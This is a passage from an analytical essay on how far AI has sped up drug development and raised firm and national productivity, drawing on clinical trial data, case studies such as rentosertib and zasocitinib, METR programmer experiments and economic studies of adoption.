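A company could also use the time it saves to find more candidates, since a team that needs 18 months instead of 54 can produce three times as many. But those candidates need trials. By Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, which account for the many candidates that fail early, each one that enters Phase I requires about $39 million of further spending before approval and about 800 volunteers. Taking 300 candidates a year into trials instead of 100 would yield 25 more medicines a year, but it would cost about $8 billion more and require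 about 160,000 more volunteers.

The money might be well spent, but trial volunteers are hard to find. The average time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. There is also little sign so far that AI has caused a large increase in drug candidates entering trials. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that the data company Citeline thinks the number of drugs in development has been fairly flat for the past few years.

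Cost estimates that include failed drugs suggest that cheaper early research is worth more than Santoro allows. Santoro argues that AI has cut costs only in the cheap part of drug development, and the nonclinical stage does account for only 6.8% of what a company spends directly on a single successful drug. But a company has to pay for about twelve candidates at that stage to get one medicine, and it waits a decade for a return. Sertkaya and colleagues put the stage at 27% of the cost once they include failures, and at 40% once they add the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. These shares are rough because they depend on a ratio from an older study.

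AI might also shorten clinical trials and the gaps between them. Software can search medical records for suitable patients and help prepare the next trial before the last one ends. An IQVIA executive writes in Applied Clinical Trials that this kind of coordination may turn out to be AI's greatest value, though IQVIA sells such services. In 2025 the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm.

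### Eroom's law

Drug companies have had better tools before, but in 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues pointed out that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had been falling for sixty years. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars have fallen about 80-fold, halving roughly every nine years since 1950.

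Drug discovery tools improved over the same period. Scannell and colleagues noted that a chemist in the 1990s could make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as before, and that working out a protein's structure took less than a thousandth of the labour it once did. These advances didn't speed up medicine, and anyone who expects narrow AI to do so has to explain why they didn't.

Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes. New drugs have to be better than the old ones, which are often good and, once their patents expire, cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since new pop songs would struggle if people never tired of the old ones. Regulators become more cautious after each scandal and rarely relax. Companies added staff and spending because they thought it would help them beat rivals. Researchers put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules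 against a single target, when older methods, such as trying compounds directly in animals, may have been better at finding drugs that worked.

The fourth cause matters most for AI, and the formula for choosing among embryos helps explain it. If a laboratory test has a correlation of *r* with how well molecules work in patients, the best of *n* molecules on that test will be better than average by *r* × *E*(*n*) standard deviations. Testing 10,000 molecules instead of 1,000 raises *E*(*n*) from 3.24 to 3.85, which increases the best molecule's advantage by 19%. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by 20%, so a slightly more predictive test helps about as much as testing ten times as many molecules. Scannell and Jim Bosley made this argument in more detail in 2016.

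An AI program that generates more molecules, or ranks them by how tightly they bind to a target, may improve *r* only a little if the target is wrong. A program that predicted which targets matter in human disease would improve it a great deal. But researchers have much less data to train such a program, because they learn whether a target was right only when a drug succeeds or fails in patients.

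The long decline stopped around 2010, and approvals per dollar then rose somewhat. In 2020 a team that included Scannell argued that the main reason was better information, such as genetic evidence linking a target to a disease. This fits the formula, because genetic evidence raises *r*. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* reports a combined success rate across all trial stages of 10.8% in 2023, the highest since 2018. Companies launched 69 new active substances worldwide that year and 79 in 2025. So the industry is producing somewhat more medicines than a few years ago, but each one still takes about as long to develop.

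### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Regulators do not record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so every count of "AI-discovered" drugs depends on the definition used. Software proposed both the target and the molecule for some of these drugs, but for others it only helped chemists choose among molecules aimed at a known target. Most of this software is narrow AI, built for chemistry or for searching biological data.

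The best-known success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies. They found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I (21 of 24) and about 40% in Phase II (four of ten). With numbers that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97% in Phase I and from 12% to 74% in Phase II.

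The comparison also depends on which industry average is used. A Phase II success rate of 40% is ordinary compared with Sertkaya and colleagues' average of 36%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research company PitchBook uses an average of 29%, which makes 40% look like an improvement. Ten molecules are too few to show whether the improvement is real.

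The Phase I advantage is more convincing, but it has several possible explanations. PitchBook suggests that AI companies may be choosing better targets. Jayatunga and colleagues think AI is good at designing molecules with the properties a drug needs, such as being safe and easily absorbed. Their explanation fits the evidence better, because better targets should mainly improve Phase II results. A more mundane possibility is that small companies with one or two drugs are more eager than large ones to call Phase I a success and move on.

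A later comparison partly deals with that problem. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes IQVIA's comparison of small companies that used AI with others of the same kind and size. Over the latest three years, the AI group's success rate in Phase I was 75%, well above that of similar companies. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. This is still good news, because if AI had merely helped weak drugs get through Phase I, the AI group should have had a lower success rate in Phase II. But the group was small, and success rates for the whole industry did not change.

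If the Phase I gain is real and later stages stay as they are, more drugs will reach patients. Santoro reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that an AI-discovered molecule's chance of getting all the way to market would roughly double, from 5–10% to 9–18%. Based on Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, raising only the Phase I success rate from 60% to 75% would increase approvals by a quarter, but it would also send a quarter more drugs into Phase II, where most would fail at greater expense than in Phase I.

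The newest count is *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an analysis by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). By December 2025 they had found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies in human trials, according to IntuitionLabs. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. The 60 completions are not a 51% success rate, because a drug can complete a trial without passing it and many of the other drugs were still in Phase I. Two years earlier, Jayatunga and colleagues had already counted ten drugs that had completed Phase II, so the two teams must define their groups differently.

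Drugs discovered quickly have still failed later. The developers of DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, finished exploratory research in less than a year. The drug entered Phase I in January 2020, when the press called it the first AI-designed drug tested in people, but its developers dropped it two years later. BenevolentAI used software to pick the target for BEN-2293, an eczema cream. In a trial with 91 adults, the cream was safe but did not meet the trial's goals for itching and inflammation.

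### Rentosertib

The strongest case for AI discovery so far is rentosertib, Insilico's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually gets steadily worse. Insilico's software proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. According to one of the trial's lead investigators, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Insilico took under 30 months to get from the start of its target search to the start of Phase I.

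In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. That amount rose by an average of 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on the placebo. Each group had only about 18 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the high-dose gain was 11 to 186 ml. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, though four of them were also taking an older drug for the disease. In the high-dose group, 67% finished the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group.

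The drug still needs a larger trial, which these results justify. Insilico registered its Phase III trial (NCT07687459) in July 2026 and gave the first patient a dose in September, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). About 320 people at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year. The main results are due around October 2029, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well. At the industry's average rates, a drug that enters Phase III has a 58% chance of approval. Because the trial takes place only in China, American regulators may want more evidence.

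Insilico began the project around 2019, so even on this schedule rentosertib would take ten or eleven years to reach patients. That is three or four years less than the average in the table, which is about the saving calculated earlier. Testing the drug in people would take more than three-quarters of the total time.

### Zasocitinib

Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval, but people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. It is a pill for psoriasis, a disease that causes itchy, scaly patches of skin, and it blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to Takeda, a Japanese drug company.

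Takeda tested zasocitinib in two main Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, against a placebo and an older pill called apremilast, according to Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on the placebo. In a separate trial, Takeda compared it with deucravacitinib, a TYK2 drug already on the market. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib, as Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026*. The FDA is reviewing zasocitinib and is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

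Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered medicine depends on the definition. Nimbus used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the scientists already knew the target. On a strict definition, chemists found the drug with the help of good software. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, rejects labels like "AI-discovered" for a molecule the company found back in 2020. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some headlines will still call it the first AI-discovered medicine. In November 2026 AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval, though a looser definition could change that.

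The result matters more than the label in judging whether narrow tools can improve medicine. Software helped chemists find a molecule that clears the skin of more than twice as many patients as another drug aimed at the same protein. This is a large benefit in the kind of problem that suits narrow tools, where the target is known and the remaining work is chemistry.

Zasocitinib will have taken about seven years from compound to decision, nearly three years less than the average from the nonclinical stage onwards. Software probably explains little of that difference. Psoriasis is common, so trials can find patients quickly, and doctors can see within 16 weeks whether the skin has cleared. Lung scarring takes much longer to measure, so rentosertib's patients need a year of treatment.

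### Covid-19 vaccines in eleven months

A new medicine can arrive much faster than this without AI. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later and gave the first volunteer a dose in March. Large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines began in July, and Britain and the United States authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in December. Design took only two days out of eleven months, which supports Yudkowsky's point that faster design would save little time.

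Companies saved time mainly by doing steps at the same time. They planned later trials while earlier ones were still running, and some animal studies overlapped with the first tests in people. Governments paid for factories and for millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators read the data as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application.

The regulators still required large randomised trials. Pfizer's had about 43,000 volunteers, and its final analysis counted 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. But regulators accepted shorter follow-up than usual. The FDA required about two months of safety data after the second dose for an emergency authorisation, and gave full approval only in August 2021.

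Conditions are rarely this good for other diseases. Scientists already knew from years of work on related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to stabilise it. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials collected enough cases within months. If the infection rate had been a tenth as high, Pfizer would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

Working in parallel is expensive when most drugs fail. At average success rates, a company that builds a factory before Phase III has a 42% chance of wasting it, and one that builds before Phase II has a 79% chance. Governments accepted such odds in 2020 because each month of the pandemic cost far more than a factory, but a company with an ordinary drug would usually be wise to wait. If AI could predict which drugs were likely to work, new medicines would arrive more often. They would also arrive sooner,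 because companies could afford to overlap more of the stages.

### A treatment for one child

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug they had designed for him alone. He was born with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to get rid of ammonia. The condition affects about one baby in a million and kills about half of them in early infancy. The drug's tiny fat droplets, like those in the Covid-19 vaccines, carried instructions for an editor that corrects a single wrong letter in the DNA of liver cells.

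The team went from diagnosis to first dose in about six months. Researchers tested the editor in cells and in mice with KJ's mutation, and checked its safety in monkeys, while manufacturers prepared the version for KJ. The FDA approved the request to treat him within a week of receiving it. After treatment, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia, and he went home that summer.

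KJ's doctors skipped Phases I to III under rules that allow an untested drug for a single patient with a life-threatening illness and no good alternative. They could do so because they knew the exact genetic error that caused his disease. Nobody knows the cause of most common diseases that precisely, and Phase II trials often fail to find it. Doctors also can't tell from one child, without a comparison group, how well the treatment works in general or how long it lasts.

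The case did change what regulators were willing to consider. Normally each new version of a gene editor would count as a new drug and need its own trials, which nobody would pay for when only a handful of people share a mutation. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway, under which a company could win approval for a way of making such treatments after success in several patients in a row. The treatment would have to correct a known cause of the disease, and patients would have to do better than the disease's usual course would predict. Where doctors can check whether the treatment hit its target, tests would have to confirm that it did. This would let evidence from one child's treatment count towards the next child's.

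The FDA has tried to shorten its review of ordinary drugs. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for some companies, promising a decision within one or two months of a complete application. Cutting the 16 months of review in the table to two would save 14 months, less than half of what faster discovery saves. But it would help drugs that have already finished their trials, so patients could benefit within a year or two instead of a decade.

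## Do gains at single tasks reach firms and national output?

Drugs that are discovered faster still need years of trials. Few other industries wait that long, so if AI makes their workers more productive, the gain should appear sooner in firms' sales and national output. So far, economists have found large gains at some tasks, small gains in most firms and very little in national statistics.

Nearly all the recent studies are about general-purpose models, usually language models adapted to a particular job. The best evidence on narrow AI comes from firms that adopted it before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

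### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 technical support agents who work by text chat. Their employer gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, which suggested replies during chats. About 1,300 agents got it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. Because they got it at different times, the economists could use difference-in-differences, comparing them with colleagues still without it.

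With the assistant, people resolved 15% more issues per hour. Newer and less skilled staff became faster and better, while the most skilled got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), reported a 34% gain for novices and low-skilled staff. The economists think the assistant spread the habits of the best staff to everyone else. If so, much of the 15% is a one-time gain from novices catching up rather than a source of continuing growth.

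Customers don't have more problems just because staff solve them faster, so the company did not necessarily produce 15% more. If the number of problems stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer hours of support. That lowers its costs, but the economy gains output only when people spend those hours on other work.

### Experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got a very different result in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools, which ran on general-purpose models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and the programmers overestimated how much time it saved them by about 40 percentage points.

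METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, a larger group and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) compare it with the first in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Group | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
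| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI probably helped more in the second trial, but both of its confidence intervals include no effect. METR (2026) also considers the newer estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the trial's rules. The missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger.

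The first trial had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two general-purpose Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot shows how quickly results about older models go out of date, though it doesn't show how either model compares with no AI.

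### From code to finished software

Programmers leave a record at every stage of their work, which makes software a good place to trace gains beyond a single task. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each adopter of an AI tool with a programmer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with present-day programmers who appeared not to use AI would have been misleading, because many of them use it privately.

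The tools were three kinds of language model: autocomplete (which suggests the next lines of code), agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
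| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

Suppose that writing code makes up half the cost of a release. With an elasticity of 0.25, the earlier formula for a task that becomes free gives 26% more releases if programmers do nothing useful with the time they save. It gives 152% more if they move to the remaining stages and are equally good at them. The measured increase of 30% is close to the lower figure, so much of the possible gain may depend on bringing people or better tools to the stages that limit releases.

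Users have not obviously benefited from the extra releases either. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

These figures leave out the software that companies write for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) includes it. The study followed about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, and compared firms that adopted coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the firms did not complete significantly more tasks or projects,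 and the results rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks. The tasks had not become longer, so a change in their length did not hide a gain. Reviews did take more time, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

Chen and Stratton find much smaller increases in code than the study of GitHub users did, partly because they count everyone at a firm that adopted the tools, including people who rarely use them. But in both studies, most of the gain disappears between writing code and finishing a product.

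### Most firms report no effect yet

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms of all kinds in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The most common use of AI was writing text with language models, followed by creating visual material and processing data with machine learning. The answers therefore mostly concern general-purpose models, and partly narrow AI.

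Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, yet 89% of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. But over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a larger productivity gain, of 2.25%.

A gain of 1.4% over three years is just under half a percentage point a year. About half of it would come from employing fewer people rather than producing more. Executives can't observe what their sales would have been without AI, so some who report no effect may have had one too small to notice.

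*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives do report productivity gains, mostly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. But the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. METR's programmers also overestimated how much AI helped them.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish surveys about chatbots, which are general-purpose models, to administrative data on pay and hours. Most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had introduced chatbots, and workers said the chatbots helped, but neither earnings nor recorded hours changed measurably. An earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) estimated the average time saved at 3%. Output could still have risen, because workers could be producing 3% more without a change in pay or hours.

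The clearest exception is Anthropic, a company that builds AI. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI had sped up research there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

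If the estimate is right, a general-purpose model has raised an organisation's rate of progress, not just its level of output. But Anthropic's staff do the kind of work that AI does best, and they build the tools themselves, so an insurer or a construction firm can't expect the same result.

### Firms that adopted narrow AI

Before language models became popular, companies mostly used AI built for particular jobs, such as assessing loans or inspecting machinery. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured how much listed American companies invested in such systems from 2010 to 2018 by looking for AI skills in employees' résumés. Firms that invested one standard deviation more had 19.5% more growth in sales over the eight years, 18.1% more in employment and 22.3% more in market value. The extra growth began two to three years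 after the investment.

Babina and colleagues checked whether firms that were already doing well simply hired more AI specialists. They found no difference in earlier growth between firms that went on to invest more in AI and those that invested less. They also looked at firms' earlier hiring links with universities that were strong in AI research, which later made specialists easier to recruit for reasons that had little to do with the firms' prospects. These links also predicted faster growth.

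But sales rose by 19.5% and employment by 18%, so sales per worker hardly changed. Babina and colleagues also found no link between AI and total factor productivity (TFP). The firms grew by launching more products, as their patents and trademarks show, and the largest firms gained most. This is the most direct evidence on whether narrow AI accelerates growth within ordinary companies, and it is discouraging. Most of the added workers would otherwise have worked elsewhere, so the firms' growth doesn't imply an equal gain in national output.

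Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, reach a more favourable result. In a sample of 2,600 innovative listed firms between 2011 and 2021, they estimate that AI raised TFP by 8.87% at firms that adopted it, while TFP fell by 0.7% at firms that did not. Even so, these figures imply an aggregate TFP gain of only 0.61%, about four months of growth at 2% a year, because the large gains were confined to adopters. The sample excludes financial firms and companies without patents, which may explain part of the disagreement.

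McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8% of about 28,500 American plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used it lightly. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), the same economists find that plants that adopted AI became less productive at first, as unfinished goods piled up while the plants bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that got through these losses later grew faster than other plants. But those plants may also have been better run, so the later gains from AI are less certain than the early losses.

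### American productivity

National statistics do not separate narrow from general-purpose AI. According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, the American accounts have no line for AI. The paper's main model links AI to higher productivity, but this result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

American productivity growth reached 2.7% in 2024, up from an average of 1% to 1.5% a year since the early 2000s, according to Marketplace (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most of this pickup began before generative AI spread and probably has other causes. They find that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They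 finished most of the analysis in June, so the paper offers little evidence on the second half of 2026. They think large and lasting productivity gains are likely in future.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet $400 on how much productivity will grow this decade. Brynjolfsson, who bet on faster growth, could win even if AI contributed little to that growth.

The most promising figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) gives these growth rates for output per worker.

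| Period | Information sector | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2026, yearly average | 7.68% | 1.22% |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |

The sector has 1.8% of the country's jobs, but its workers each produce about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of real output. Six extra percentage points of growth in the sector therefore add about 0.4 points to national growth, a little under half of the difference between 1.22% and 2.17%.

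Not all of it comes from using AI, however. A data centre produces a lot with few employees, so adding data centres raises the sector's output per worker even if nobody in an existing job gets more done. One good year is also weak evidence of AI's effect in a sector that was already growing six times as fast as the economy.

### Output from building data centres

Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using them. Statisticians count the buildings and equipment as investment, then subtract imports, which were produced abroad. If an American data centre costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for imported chips and servers, building it adds $4 billion to US GDP.

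*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) applies this reasoning to software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment. These contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. Their net contribution varied a lot because imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. The categories also include ordinary software and office computers, so they do not isolate AI's contribution.

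Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. Fortune's figures from October 2026 imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. The increase of $330 billion is about 1% of American GDP. If half of it went on imports or projects abroad, it would add about half a percentage point to growth in 2026. If the companies spent $740 billion again in 2027, their investment would add nothing to that year's growth.

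Two side effects make the net contribution smaller. Data centres compete with other projects for money, and the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that lower housing investment has offset some of the boom. Carollo and colleagues add that data centre demand has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, so part of the extra spending reflects higher prices rather than more equipment.

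Soto and colleagues look for gains from AI use by comparing industries according to how much of their work AI could affect. Information, finance and professional services are highly exposed, while construction, transport and hospitality are not. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but it also did before generative AI, and the trends have stayed fairly consistent. Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). The visible effect of AI on American output therefore still comes mainly from building data centres.

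### Why the gains shrink

One reason is that people use AI for only a small part of the week. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged 1.5 hours a week. If AI makes someone 15% faster for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, that person gets about 0.6% more done. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to detect in the national figures.

Time saved also doesn't always become useful output. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2. People may use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive data display that a project hardly needs. Even the lower figures may be too high, because only about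 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the smallest gains were reported by METR's own staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged AI's help in the first trial.

Statistics can also miss real gains. Suppose AI lets a translator do twice as many pages a day, and competition halves the price of a page. The translator's revenue stays the same. If statisticians measure the fall in price correctly, they record twice as much output, but if they miss it, they record no change. They can just as easily miss better quality at the same price. AI's contribution may also appear in the wrong place, for example when a bank buys an AI service and passes the benefit to its customers.

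Statisticians count the hours that employees spend on training and redesigning work, but often not the value of what the firm learns. Measured productivity is then too low while firms prepare and too high later, when they benefit from the preparation. Economists call this pattern a "productivity J-curve". McElheran and colleagues could see the unfinished goods and new robots in factories, so they concluded that the early losses there were largely real rather than measurement errors.

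Finally, the gains may take longer to appear. Soto and colleagues note that productivity lagged investment by years with earlier technologies of this kind, partly because reorganising a firm takes time.

These explanations imply different futures. If people use AI too little, the gains should grow as they use it more. If most of the benefit is unmeasured, it has already arrived. If later stages of work are the bottleneck, using AI more will help little until firms improve those stages too. The evidence from software supports the bottleneck explanation most directly, because Chen and Stratton counted finished tasks instead of relying on prices and revenue. But programmers use AI far more than most people do, and for many other workers, the few hours they use it are probably a sufficient explanation.

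### What acceleration would look like

National productivity growth varies too much from year to year to show quickly whether gains at single tasks have raised it. If growth typically strays 1.5 percentage points from its average, economists would need about nine years of data to tell a lasting one-point rise from chance, and 36 years for a half-point rise. A jump in growth from 2% to 9% would be clear within a year or so, even allowing for a temporary boom.

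Comparisons between industries could give an earlier signal. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries highly exposed to AI and those that are not, for productivity gains alongside investment in data centres, and for lasting changes in the jobs of exposed workers. The gap would be stronger evidence of AI's effect if it also appeared in countries that use AI heavily but build few data centres, and if it lasted after data-centre construction fell.

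Evidence from firms should change as well. In software, releases and use of new programs would have to start catching up with the growth in code. For narrow AI, the sign would be higher output per worker at firms like those Babina and colleagues studied, where eight years of investment brought mainly more products and staff.

Even a clear gain in the exposed industries could be a one-time increase. It would count as an acceleration only if the faster growth continued after most firms had adopted the tools.

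## How fast can existing organisations change?

Suppose AI will eventually make an economy 50% larger than it would otherwise have been. If firms take ten years to put it to full use, annual growth rises by about four percentage points, which would be obvious. If they take forty years, it rises by about one point, which economists could mistake for a run of good years. People who expect rapid change soon and people who expect it over decades often agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about how long organisations will take to use it.

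### From invention to daily use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will take decades to change the economy. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and then organisations, habits and laws adapt. Narayanan uses programming as an example in a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, code editors built on them are the product, and people who make simple apps for themselves are the early adopters.

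Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still take time. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are therefore not evidence against it, but a quick reorganisation of ordinary firms would be.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes hurt people. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas. More complex models are harder to test. Epic, which makes hospital software, for example, sold a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether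 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment.

Learning is also slower when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess within hours because it could lose any number of games without harming anyone. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but that has taken over two decades because developers can take only slightly more risk in each round than in the last.

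### The electric motor

The usual precedent for slow adoption is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount, the productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear in the statistics.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Managers had to work this out by experiment, one industry at a time. They also had to hire and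 train people differently, because the new layout gave workers more autonomy.

The redesign itself probably took less than forty years. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until around 1920. Companies still had to build the power stations, and an owner with a working steam factory had good reason to wait until it wore out. AI reaches an office through computers it already has, so that part of the delay should be much shorter, but the redesign may still be slow. An insurer that uses AI to draft the same letters for the same chain of approvals is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old system of belts.

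### Why productivity can fall first

Reorganising costs money before it brings any in, and official statistics mostly leave out the know-how a firm gains along the way. Measured productivity therefore dips and later overshoots, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

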